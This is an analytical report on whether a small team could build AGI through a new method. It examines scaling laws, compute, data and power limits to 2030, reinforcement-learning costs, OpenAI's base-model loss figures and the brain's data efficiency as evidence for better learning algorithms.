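# Could a new AI paradigm let a small team build AGI by insight?

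## The claim, its four steps and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In recent years most people have expected a handful of very large firms to build it first, because each generation of the best systems has taken far more computing power than the last and few organisations can pay for that. Some researchers and investors now argue that today's method will fall short, that a much better one exists, and that a small group with the right idea could overtake firms with far bigger budgets.

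This is partly a return to a scenario that writers on AI risk often discussed a decade or two ago, in which AGI came from a small project. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who still holds much of that view, retells it in *Foom & Doom 1*. A small team builds a program that improves itself, going from unimpressive to superhuman in days, weeks or perhaps months on very little hardware. Byrnes calls this "brain in a box in a basement" and credits it above all to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this scenario, the idea is scarce, but almost any competent group has enough hardware. The scenario combines a claim about who builds AGI with a claim about how fast it becomes superhuman, and either could be true without the other. This report is about the first claim, and speed matters here only because it affects how long a leader stays ahead.

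### What scaling changed

Scaling means improving a model by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a known training recipe. Researchers found that the gains from doing this follow regular curves, which they named scaling laws. For a language model that learns to predict the next piece of text, the prediction error, or loss, falls roughly as a power of the computing power spent:

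L(C) ≈ k · C^(−α)

Here C is the computing power, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Each tenfold increase in C cuts the loss by the same fraction, whatever the starting point. More careful versions add a minimum error that no model can remove. The curve doesn't show which abilities will appear at which level of loss, but a firm can estimate before it spends the money that a larger run will give a better predictor. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that companies love the recipe because it is a low-risk way to invest. Paying researchers to look for new ideas gives companies no such assurance of a better result.

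The best-known general argument for scaling, Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), predates most of scaling's successes. It draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use more computation win in the end, by a large margin. Sutton's reason is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, but researchers usually work as if the amount available were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their systems to get results within the life of a project. Soon afterwards, much more computation becomes available, and general methods outperform those systems. For example, the chess programs that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game.

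Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues against building human expertise into AI systems by hand. People often stretch it into an argument against small teams with clever ideas, but it is compatible with a new general method that learns more from the same computation. If Sutton is right, though, such a method should work even better for whoever owns the most hardware, which would be a disadvantage for a small team.

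By 2026 the AI industry was treating the scaling laws as a guide to which companies would win. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that technology leaders argue those with the most computing power will build the most advanced systems and take most of the profit. They also cite Epoch AI's count of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres, which is on course to reach about 200 million by the end of 2028.

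### Four steps

The claim that a small team could build AGI by insight needs four things to be true.

1. Today's recipe slows down or stops short of AGI.
2. A far better method exists.
3. A small group can find that method, and demonstrate it, with what it can afford.
4. The group keeps its lead long enough to matter.

"Today's recipe" means training a large transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, in two stages. The model first learns to predict vast amounts of data, which is called pre-training. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to a score.

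Any of the four steps can fail while the others hold. For example, a better method may exist, and a small laboratory may have it, but if today's recipe keeps working, large firms could reach AGI with it before the new method matters. It is also hard to judge whether the recipe is slowing, because one part can stall while others improve. According to the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines once announced that scaling was dead because companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI has since published its own loss figures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with nearly all the progress in between coming from later stages of training. From GPT-5.3 on, pre-training again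 improved substantially. OpenAI acknowledges that it measured on a small amount of held-out data, so the shape of the curve is somewhat uncertain. Still, it would have been wrong to infer from flat pre-training that the whole recipe had stalled.

If the current approach to AI stalled, that would not show that a better one exists. The field could remain stuck for a long time. People who argue for new methods often infer from a slowdown alone that something else will take over. That claim needs separate evidence, such as the fact that humans learn from much less data than current models.

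A better method might also exist but be out of a small group's reach. Some ideas look ordinary in a small test and prove useful only in a large one. Patel pressed Sutskever on this, saying that the transformer became the standard design after people had validated it with more and more computing power. He asked how a laboratory with fifty ideas and modest hardware would know which one was the next transformer. Sutskever accepted the history but replied that a company doing something different does not need the largest scale to convince itself and others. A small group could also fail at this step if someone at a large firm, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI systems, finds the method first.

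Lastly, the group may succeed but then lose its lead when larger firms learn the method and run it on far more chips. Sutskever acknowledges that when everyone works within one paradigm, computing power becomes one of the main things that set them apart.

The claim is demanding because all four conditions must hold. If each had a 50% chance, given that the ones before it held, the claim would have a one in sixteen chance of being true, or about 6%. Those odds are only an illustration, and the conditions affect one another. A method that needs very little computing power is easier for a small group to find, but it is also easier for everyone else to copy, which makes the group's lead harder to keep.

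### What "small" means

A team can be small because it has few people, because it has little computing power, or because it works outside the largest firms. People often assume these go together, and they did for AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the present era of neural networks. Three people at the University of Toronto built it and trained it on two graphics processors (GPUs). A handful of researchers designed the transformer in 2017, also with little hardware by today's standards (Sutskever says that no experiment in the paper used more than 64 GPUs), but nearly all of them worked at Google. The transformer is therefore decent evidence that a few people can find a key idea with little computing power, but it isn't evidence that a team outside the largest firms can do so.

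A company with few people can have more computing power than any university group and still have much less than the largest AI companies. Suppose a company of fifty people has raised $3 billion, the same amount as Sutskever's start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised when he spoke to Patel, and spends $1 billion a year on chips. The computation used to train a model is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that Anthropic used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Anthropic's comments suggest that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. On those figures, the company could pay for twenty or more such runs every year, which no university group could do. But it would spend only about a ninth of what OpenAI had projected for research computing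 in 2025, which was roughly $9 billion according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

If that company built AGI, it would prove right those who say that a few good people outside the giants can get ahead, but it would not be evidence for the basement scenario. Governments that regulate AI through chips and data centres could still find a firm that rents tens of thousands of processors, but they would probably miss a team that needed only a few graphics cards. The basement scenario would also allow more imitators, since far more groups can buy a few graphics cards than can raise a billion dollars.

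### What "new" means

Claims about new methods range over at least four degrees of novelty. The mildest is a refinement, such as better data, better settings or a small change to a design that everyone already uses. Together, refinements can produce large gains. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* found that training a network to AlexNet's level took 44 times less computing power than it had in 2012. Cheaper hardware alone would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. The networks that achieved this still belonged to the same broad family as AlexNet.

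A new architecture changes the structure of the network. In the data behind *AI and Efficiency*, the transformer matches the translation quality of a leading 2014 system with 61 times less computing power.

A new way of learning is a change in how a model acquires its skills and what signal it learns from. Adding reinforcement learning to pre-training was such a change. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release and the learning alters the model itself, would be another.

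The most radical degree is a method that reaches the same ability with orders of magnitude less computing power. The older picture of a small team building AGI depends on it, and Byrnes still expects it. Unlike the other three degrees, which describe means, this one describes a result that a new architecture or a new way of learning might or might not produce.

A method's effective compute is E × C, where E is its efficiency and C is the compute it uses. A better version of the current recipe raises E, so the loss becomes k · (E·C)^(−α) and the developer moves further along the same curve for the same money. A new paradigm, in the sense that matters here, has a different curve. Byrnes points to an early example in a well-known 2020 paper on scaling laws, where transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language network, have different curves. He takes this as a reason to set today's curves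 aside when thinking about a future method. That is fair, but the difference between those two curves doesn't tell us in which direction a third will differ, or by how much.

A new paradigm may still need a great deal of computing power. The transformer greatly reduced the computing power needed for a fixed task, and firms responded by training vastly larger transformers. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot. As Sutskever describes it, the model makes very long attempts at a task and learns relatively little from each, so a developer can put a great deal of computing power into it. He had gathered from posts on Twitter that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, which is weak evidence for the exact balance but fits his explanation. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI had used less computing power for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's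 because it had shifted effort to the later stages of training. Epoch AI expected the figure to rise again once OpenAI had worked out how to scale those stages. A new recipe may need little computing power for a time simply because nobody yet knows how to use more. If small teams get an opening at all, it seems likely to come during that period.

### How much computing power

Training compute is the computation used in a model's final training run. It excludes experiment compute, which developers use to try out ideas before and alongside that run, and which can be larger. The figures below cover only final runs. The first two come from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which gives the transformer's total in petaflop/s-days (one of these is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). The other two come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

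| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | OpenAI, from counting operations |
| Original transformer | 2017 | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 16 | OpenAI, converted |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 45 million | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 billion | Epoch AI, its largest known run |

These numbers vary in reliability. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's training compute in two ways, by counting the operations in the network and by multiplying the speed of the two graphics cards by the five to six days they ran, and the results were within about 10% of each other. Developers now disclose much less. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, even the "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of three either way, and the "speculative" ones by a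 factor of 31. Errors that large could account for the difference between two current models, but not for a million-fold gap.

Grok 4 is also unlikely to be the largest training run by now. Epoch AI (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold a year since 2020. Two forum posts, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* and *My picture of the present in AI*, put Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP or slightly more. The second bases its estimate on hardware. About 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for three months at 40% of their rated speed, would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. Both figures are educated guesses, and neither comes from Anthropic or Epoch AI.

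Hardware has improved so much that, on paper, a single H100 at 40% of the same rated speed would finish the original transformer's training run in under three hours, ignoring differences in number format. That is the time needed to repeat the run once the design is known, and it leaves out everything the researchers tried that did not work.

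## Whether scaling is reaching its limits

The claim that a small team could build AGI by insight starts from the premise that progress with current methods is slowing. People who say that scaling is "hitting a wall" may mean that each improvement costs far more than the last, or that developers will run out of something they need, such as data, electricity, chips or money. They may also mean that current methods can never produce some ability, however large the model. Rising costs favour whoever can pay them, while a shortage holds back the largest firms and gives other methods time to catch up. AGI requires a new method only if current methods cannot produce some necessary ability at any affordable size.

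### What each further gain costs

The scaling law L(C) ≈ k · C^(−α) has rising costs built into it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who published the best-known early measurements in 2020, put α at about 0.05. If a developer spends 100 times as much computing power, the new loss as a share of the old one is

100^(−0.05) = 10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79

so the loss falls by about a fifth. A second hundredfold increase takes another fifth off what is left, which means that 10,000 times the original computing power still leaves 63% of the original loss. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the computing power, or about a million.

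The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord rearranged the formula in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the computing power needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, data as the 11th and parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed grew that fast. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed, but according to Ord they lower the constant k without changing the exponent. The curve in the Chinchilla study (Hoffmann et al., 2022) bends slightly away from a power law, towards even higher resource requirements. A minimum error that no model can remove would produce the same kind of bend.

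All of this was true when scaling began, so it can't by itself be evidence that scaling is ending. Ord notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-2, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each was clearly better than the last. Firms kept scaling because the possible reward was enormous and a big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any earlier experiment. Ord adds that if revenue grows faster than spending, the result is a market with a few players, each investing as much as it can. A small team would have to break into roughly that kind of market today, and it will last only as long as firms can afford the next increase in computing power.

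### Data, power, chips and money

A scaling law can still hold after developers have lost the means to exploit it. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, points out that the law would be false only if loss began to depend on computing power in a different way, and a shortage of chips or text wouldn't show that. For a developer deciding what to build next, though, a shortage is as much of a problem as a false law would be.

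Several groups have estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers chips and the trend itself, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* covers power at a single site. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) repeats Epoch AI's ranges for linked sites and for data. The multiples below are relative to GPT-4's training compute, taken as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

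| Input | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at the recent rate | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 |
| Power, one campus of 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power, linked sites totalling 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 |
| Data (text, images, audio, video) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |

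The trend fits under the upper end of every range but not under the lower end for power or data, so these estimates are better evidence that scaling probably won't reach its limits before 2030 than that no limit is in sight. The conclusion also depends on which trend one extends. Reaching 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030 means growth of just under four-fold a year from 2023. That is about the pace of the largest runs since GPT-4, if the rough figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos is right. The five-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures across frontier language models since 2020 would instead give about 80,000 times GPT-4 by 2030, close to the limit for chips.

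Data looks like the least certain input. The range rests on a stock of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (the pieces of text, image or sound that a model processes), and *AI Sovereignty* cautions that much of it may be poor or unsuited to a given model. Text alone is in shorter supply. According to the forum comment on scaling laws, it is plausibly a problem already at 2026 levels of computing power and probably a serious one for models trained in 2028–2030. Epoch AI also lists a possible shortage of good environments for reinforcement learning, meaning the tasks and scoring rules on which a model practises. Unlike text, these have to be purpose-built.

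Power seems manageable for some years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4–16 gigawatts and that American construction will probably support about 10, which is well within that range but short of the top. Today's largest data centres are only now approaching one gigawatt.

The difficulty with chips lies mainly in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could still take logic production from makers of phones and other products, but there is almost nobody left to take packaging and memory from, so growth there depends on new factories. A new chip plant takes three to five years to build. Even so, according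 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the leading companies can sustain growth for a while by claiming a larger share of the AI chips already made.

The compute used in training runs can't keep growing five-fold a year indefinitely. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times a year, and a run that grows faster than total capacity eventually uses all of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the largest developers don't yet hold most of the world's AI computing power, but concludes that further scaling would need the whole build-out to accelerate. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so accelerating the build-out would take dramatic changes in the economy.

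Longer construction times may also slow scaling. Colossus, the xAI cluster that trained Grok 4, drew about 300 megawatts when Epoch AI wrote *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A cluster ten times larger could need more than a million processors, and Meta's planned site of over 1.5 gigawatts has a lead time of four to five years. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, calculates that the frontier training system due at OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026 has about 160 times the raw speed of the one that trained GPT-4 in 2022, and argues that this pace of growth won't continue past the end of the decade. Epoch AI's broader study, *AI in 2030*, is more optimistic and finds that continued growth is feasible for every input. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

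Developers might also stop scaling on purpose. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a level of model quality they will not pass until they can monitor such systems better.

A slowdown around 2028 to 2030 therefore seems quite possible. It would help a small team only a little, because the largest firms would grow more slowly but keep their chips, which would provide thousands of times more computing power than a small team could afford.

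### Whether the recipe has a ceiling

A ceiling on what scaling can achieve would be a better argument for new ideas than limits on money or data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes the two and describes one possible ceiling, which it calls the abstraction barrier. A model pre-trained on human writing learns ready-made human concepts, so it might never learn to form new ones from raw data. If so, a larger model trained the same way would have the same gap.

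Ilya Sutskever makes a broader version of this argument. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried many things to see what worked, and 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling, when everyone did the same thing. Now, he says, it is back to research, "just with big computers". He expects that 100 times more scale would make a difference but doubts it would transform everything. His main evidence is a mismatch between models' test scores and their behaviour. A model that does well on hard exams may introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

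Sutskever compares such a model to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. He thinks a student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He suspects that companies unintentionally make the mismatch worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the published tests. He thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

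Sutskever, the most quoted advocate of an "age of research", soon narrowed the claim. On 28 November 2025 he wrote on X that scaling would keep improving models and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing, as The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports. His claim is hard to test because he says he can't freely discuss his ideas about the missing principle. He also runs a company whose value depends on his being right.

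Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long held the stronger view that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Sutskever credits him with the observation that a young person learns to drive after about ten hours of practice. This is a good reason to believe that a more efficient way of learning exists, but a weaker reason to believe that scaling has a limit, because an inefficient learner with enough data may still reach human-level intelligence.

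In *How well does RL scale* (October 2025), Ord argues that scaling reinforcement learning is so expensive that cost would act as a ceiling in practice. He uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Both charts show o1's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students. One plots the score against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computing power used for answering, known as inference.

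1. With 100 times more inference, the score rises from about 20% to about 80%.
2. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rises only from about 33% to about 66%. The line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more.
3. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.
4. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference is worth about as much as 100 times more pre-training, which is roughly the gap between one numbered GPT generation and the next.
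5. Doubling the orders of magnitude again gives about a million times more reinforcement learning for the equivalent of one GPT generation.

Such increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. Ord estimates that it cost about 1% as much as pre-training for o1. By the time of Grok 4, the two stages were about equal, judging by a chart from xAI. At that point, ten times more reinforcement learning multiplies the whole training bill by 5.5, and a further millionfold increase would mean replacing every processor in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size. Ord concluded that the industry might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, though he later agreed in the comments that this sentence was stronger than he had intended.

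One commenter pointed out to Ord that reinforcement learning lets new models do things the old model couldn't do with any amount of extra inference. Even if GPT-4 and GPT-5 both think for as long as they usefully can, GPT-5 does much better. Ord replied that most of the benefit does come through longer chains of thought, which someone has to pay for every time the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) largely supports his view, but notes that many tasks in METR's test suite, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, were out of reach at any amount of inference until reinforcement learning made them possible.

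Another commenter found a gap in Ord's explanation. Ord says that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as predicting text does. A constant inefficiency of that kind would shift the line sideways on a logarithmic chart without making it flatter. The line would flatten only if the inefficiency grew as training went on, which Ord's explanation doesn't establish.

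The most damaging reply, to my reading of the exchange, concerns the evidence.

 

Epoch AI advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt". OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord estimated his slopes from a handful of points. Epoch AI also cites a much smaller-scale experiment in which a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope of a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to optimise reinforcement learning while it made up a tiny part of its costs, so the o1 charts may describe an early, inefficient version of the method.

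### What the models of 2025 and 2026 show

AI progress does not appear to have slowed in the two years after late 2024, when headlines first announced that scaling was running out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began to rise faster at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. As of November 2026, Epoch AI still put the gain at 14 points a year since the first reasoning model, in September 2024. For comparison, the leading models of late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored about 154 and 152.

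A single test is a poor way to judge whether scaling is reaching its limits. Zvi explains that scores on a fixed benchmark usually follow an S-shaped curve because most of its questions are about equally hard. Models fail nearly all of them, then quickly pass most of them, then stall on the few that are ambiguous or impossible, so the final plateau reflects the test. OpenAI notes that models had largely exhausted the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 by the time of GPT-4.

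The leading models in November 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra matches Fable on Epoch AI's index, and all three are within four points of each other on Artificial Analysis's index. The results that attracted the most attention were in mathematics. Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

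That is evidence against the view that the recipe would stall well below expert level. It is weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because a proof of an old conjecture might combine concepts that people already had. A better test would be whether a model can build a new theory. One of OpenAI's mathematics papers may contain one, according to Zvi, but other researchers dispute this because they think the paper should have cited earlier work.

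The unevenness that Sutskever described has also lasted. Once a shortcut is removed from Anthropic's benchmark for taste in AI safety research, newer models score worse than older ones and some fall below chance, though Zvi acknowledges that the benchmark's "right" answers may be matters of opinion. He also finds that models still write poor prose and barely improved at persuasion during 2026, and he judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. These findings fit the claim that current models are missing something, but they don't show that a larger model of the same kind would lack it too, and two years of steady gains are a reason to doubt that it would.

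### The loss of OpenAI's base models

Benchmark scores reflect every stage of training, but OpenAI's November 2026 disclosure isolates the first stage, pre-training. For each base model, which is the model as it stands after pre-training, the company published the log-perplexity, or loss L, on text the model had not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model that scored about 0.76, that model began to solve open mathematical problems that the company had been posing for more than a year.

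If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.91 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 means 2.1. The loss fell by 16%, a little less than it would with a hundredfold increase in computing power under the early exponent. The two figures come from different data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a modest change in loss can matter a lot. Pachocki admits that nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and doesn't know what they will be.

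The series supports pre-training more than sceptics in 2025 would have predicted. Ord's argument about reinforcement learning assumed that pre-training had stalled, which was roughly true of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2, but they improved steeply afterwards. OpenAI credits the improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, without saying how much each contributed, and in smaller part to AI systems helping with the work. Microsoft has since measured its own MAI-2 Base on the same data at 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a second large company has reached a similar level.

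The measurements have weaknesses, some of which OpenAI lists itself. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which is a narrow sample. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Good reasoning makes a model far more capable without reducing its loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Zvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but doubts that the lower loss must have caused them, since everything else was improving at the same time. He also reports Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which Zvi thinks is unlikely but possible.

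One possible artefact comes from the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces. OpenAI changed it between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the series corrects for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut text into fewer, longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. Without a correction, later models would look worse than they are, and the series would hide some progress between 2023 and 2025. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models and found that differences between tokenizers could shift perplexity by up to 21.6%. This problem should affect the steep fall in 2026 less if, as seems likely, OpenAI kept the same tokenizer throughout it.

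### Scale, method and whether the paradigm has already changed

OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly after pre-training, through a new method that was itself scaled up. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased the computing power for reinforcement learning about a millionfold, while at most doubling the total cost of training. The new idea made it useful to add computing power to a part of training where doing so was still cheap, and firms then added it as fast as they could. The available evidence isn't enough to divide the gains between method and scale by percentage, and any split would depend on whether one credits the millionfold increase to the idea or to the chips.

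Whether reasoning training was a paradigm shift depends on how strictly one requires a new paradigm to follow a different scaling curve. Before it, developers could predict most of a model's abilities from its pre-training. Afterwards, abilities also depended on reinforcement learning and on how long the model spent on each answer, and each of these has its own curve. By that standard the recipe did change, and Sutskever calls it a move from one type of scaling to another.

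There is also a good case that reasoning training, though a new way of learning, still depended on pre-training. The network was still a transformer, pre-trained in the same way, and OpenAI describes the later stages as drawing out abilities that the base model already has. GPT-4 could use chains of thought productively before anyone trained it specifically to do so, which led OpenAI to build reasoning models. Reasoning training did not make computing power less important, and a group without a strong base model, which is very expensive to produce, had nothing to apply it to.

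The shift to reasoning models is the most relevant recent precedent for the small-team claim, and it is discouraging. It came while the older kind of scaling was stalling, much as advocates of a new paradigm would expect, but one of the largest firms found it and the others soon trained reasoning models too. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen to pre-training. He notes that simple insights in deep learning have gone unnoticed for years, which is what a small team would hope for. But he expects AI systems to start finding them in large numbers, perhaps as soon as 2027, and the firms with the best models would benefit first.

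## Whether a far more efficient way of learning exists

A small team can't build AGI by insight unless a much better method exists. The main evidence for one is the human brain, which learns a wide range of skills from far less data than a language model is trained on, using roughly 20 watts of power. People who expect a new paradigm call this an existence proof, arguing that if nature produced such a learner, engineers should in principle be able to build one.

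### The argument from the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues that a group of people can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from anyone more capable than themselves, so some algorithm must be able to do the same. No AI system at the time was anywhere near doing that alone, and he expected that language models never would.

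People also learn from little data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much. Similarly, a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, but AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with one after millions of hours of demonstrations.

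Another premise is that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading model fill terabytes. A baby can therefore inherit only instructions for growing a network and teaching it. Byrnes adds that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it starts out more or less random. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and computers.

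Sutskever accepted, in conversation with Patel, that evolution may explain why people are so good at seeing, hearing and moving. He thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But evolution is a less likely explanation for how people learn mathematics and coding, which hardly existed until recently. If people learn such subjects quickly and reliably, he said, they "might have just better machine learning, period". Patel pointed out that models already outperform the average person in these subjects, so the claim is about how people learn them, not how good they get.

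Sutskever and Byrnes both conclude that today's models lack some general principle of learning. Byrnes calls it the "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks that whoever finds it will need hardly any computing power. Sutskever hasn't made that claim, and he has raised billions of dollars to look for the principle.

The genome premise is weaker than it sounds. Even 1.5% of 750 megabytes is about 11 megabytes, or well over 100,000 lines of program text. A commenter under Byrnes's post suggested that the brain might depend on twenty separate innovations, each hard to find. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful before the next arrived. If so, researchers in different laboratories could find them one at a time, and no single insight would produce AGI. Byrnes replied that an incomplete version would do nothing impressive that existing AI can't already do. Another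 commenter compared the problem to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece, which may not run until the last piece is in place. Nobody knows enough about the cortex to say who is right. Byrnes notes that dozens of theories about its layers contradict one another.

### How much of the data gap is real

Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post from June 2026, argues that most comparisons of sample efficiency are unfair because they compare a person with years of experience to a network that starts from nothing. It cites an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the things players normally rely on in a simple platform game, for example by changing how ladders looked and replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks. When all the main visual cues were hidden at once,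 the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many resorted to memorising moves.

So people learn a new game quickly largely because they already know a lot. That doesn't remove the gap, because a child had to learn much of this from experience. A count of lifetime data already includes that experience and leaves out only what evolution supplied.

Patel gives two reasons to doubt that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training. The first is the size of the genome, and the second is that models need enormous amounts of data even after pre-training. Teaching a model each new professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and scoring rules. A common training method also has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

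Evolution may still have supplied something small and important, such as the rewards that steer learning. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever takes this as a hint that evolution gave people a rough sense of how well things are going, which they need to act sensibly. Curiosity and hunger would be similar built-in signals. These rewards could fit in the genome, but evolution spent hundreds of millions of years tuning them, and engineers would have to find a substitute.

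Sensory data doesn't seem to explain the gap in sample efficiency between people and deep learning. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that a child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of twelve, around 15 times the information in a very large text corpus. But Byrnes replied in the comments that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are basically as capable as everyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. They shouldn't be if human ability depended mostly on visual data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, makes the same point and also considers whether the gap exists because children choose what to learn about. In theory this could account for the whole gap, but the things children choose to look at don't seem especially informative.

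Size explains some of the difference. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If one synapse counts as one parameter, that is 15 times the rumoured size of Anthropic's Mythos, and larger models need less data. The Chinchilla study's formula shows how much less:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. The computing power for a run is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term. An infinitely large model would make the parameter term vanish, so the data term could grow to 1.82 times its old size with no change in the loss. That allows the developer to cut the data by a factor of

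1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

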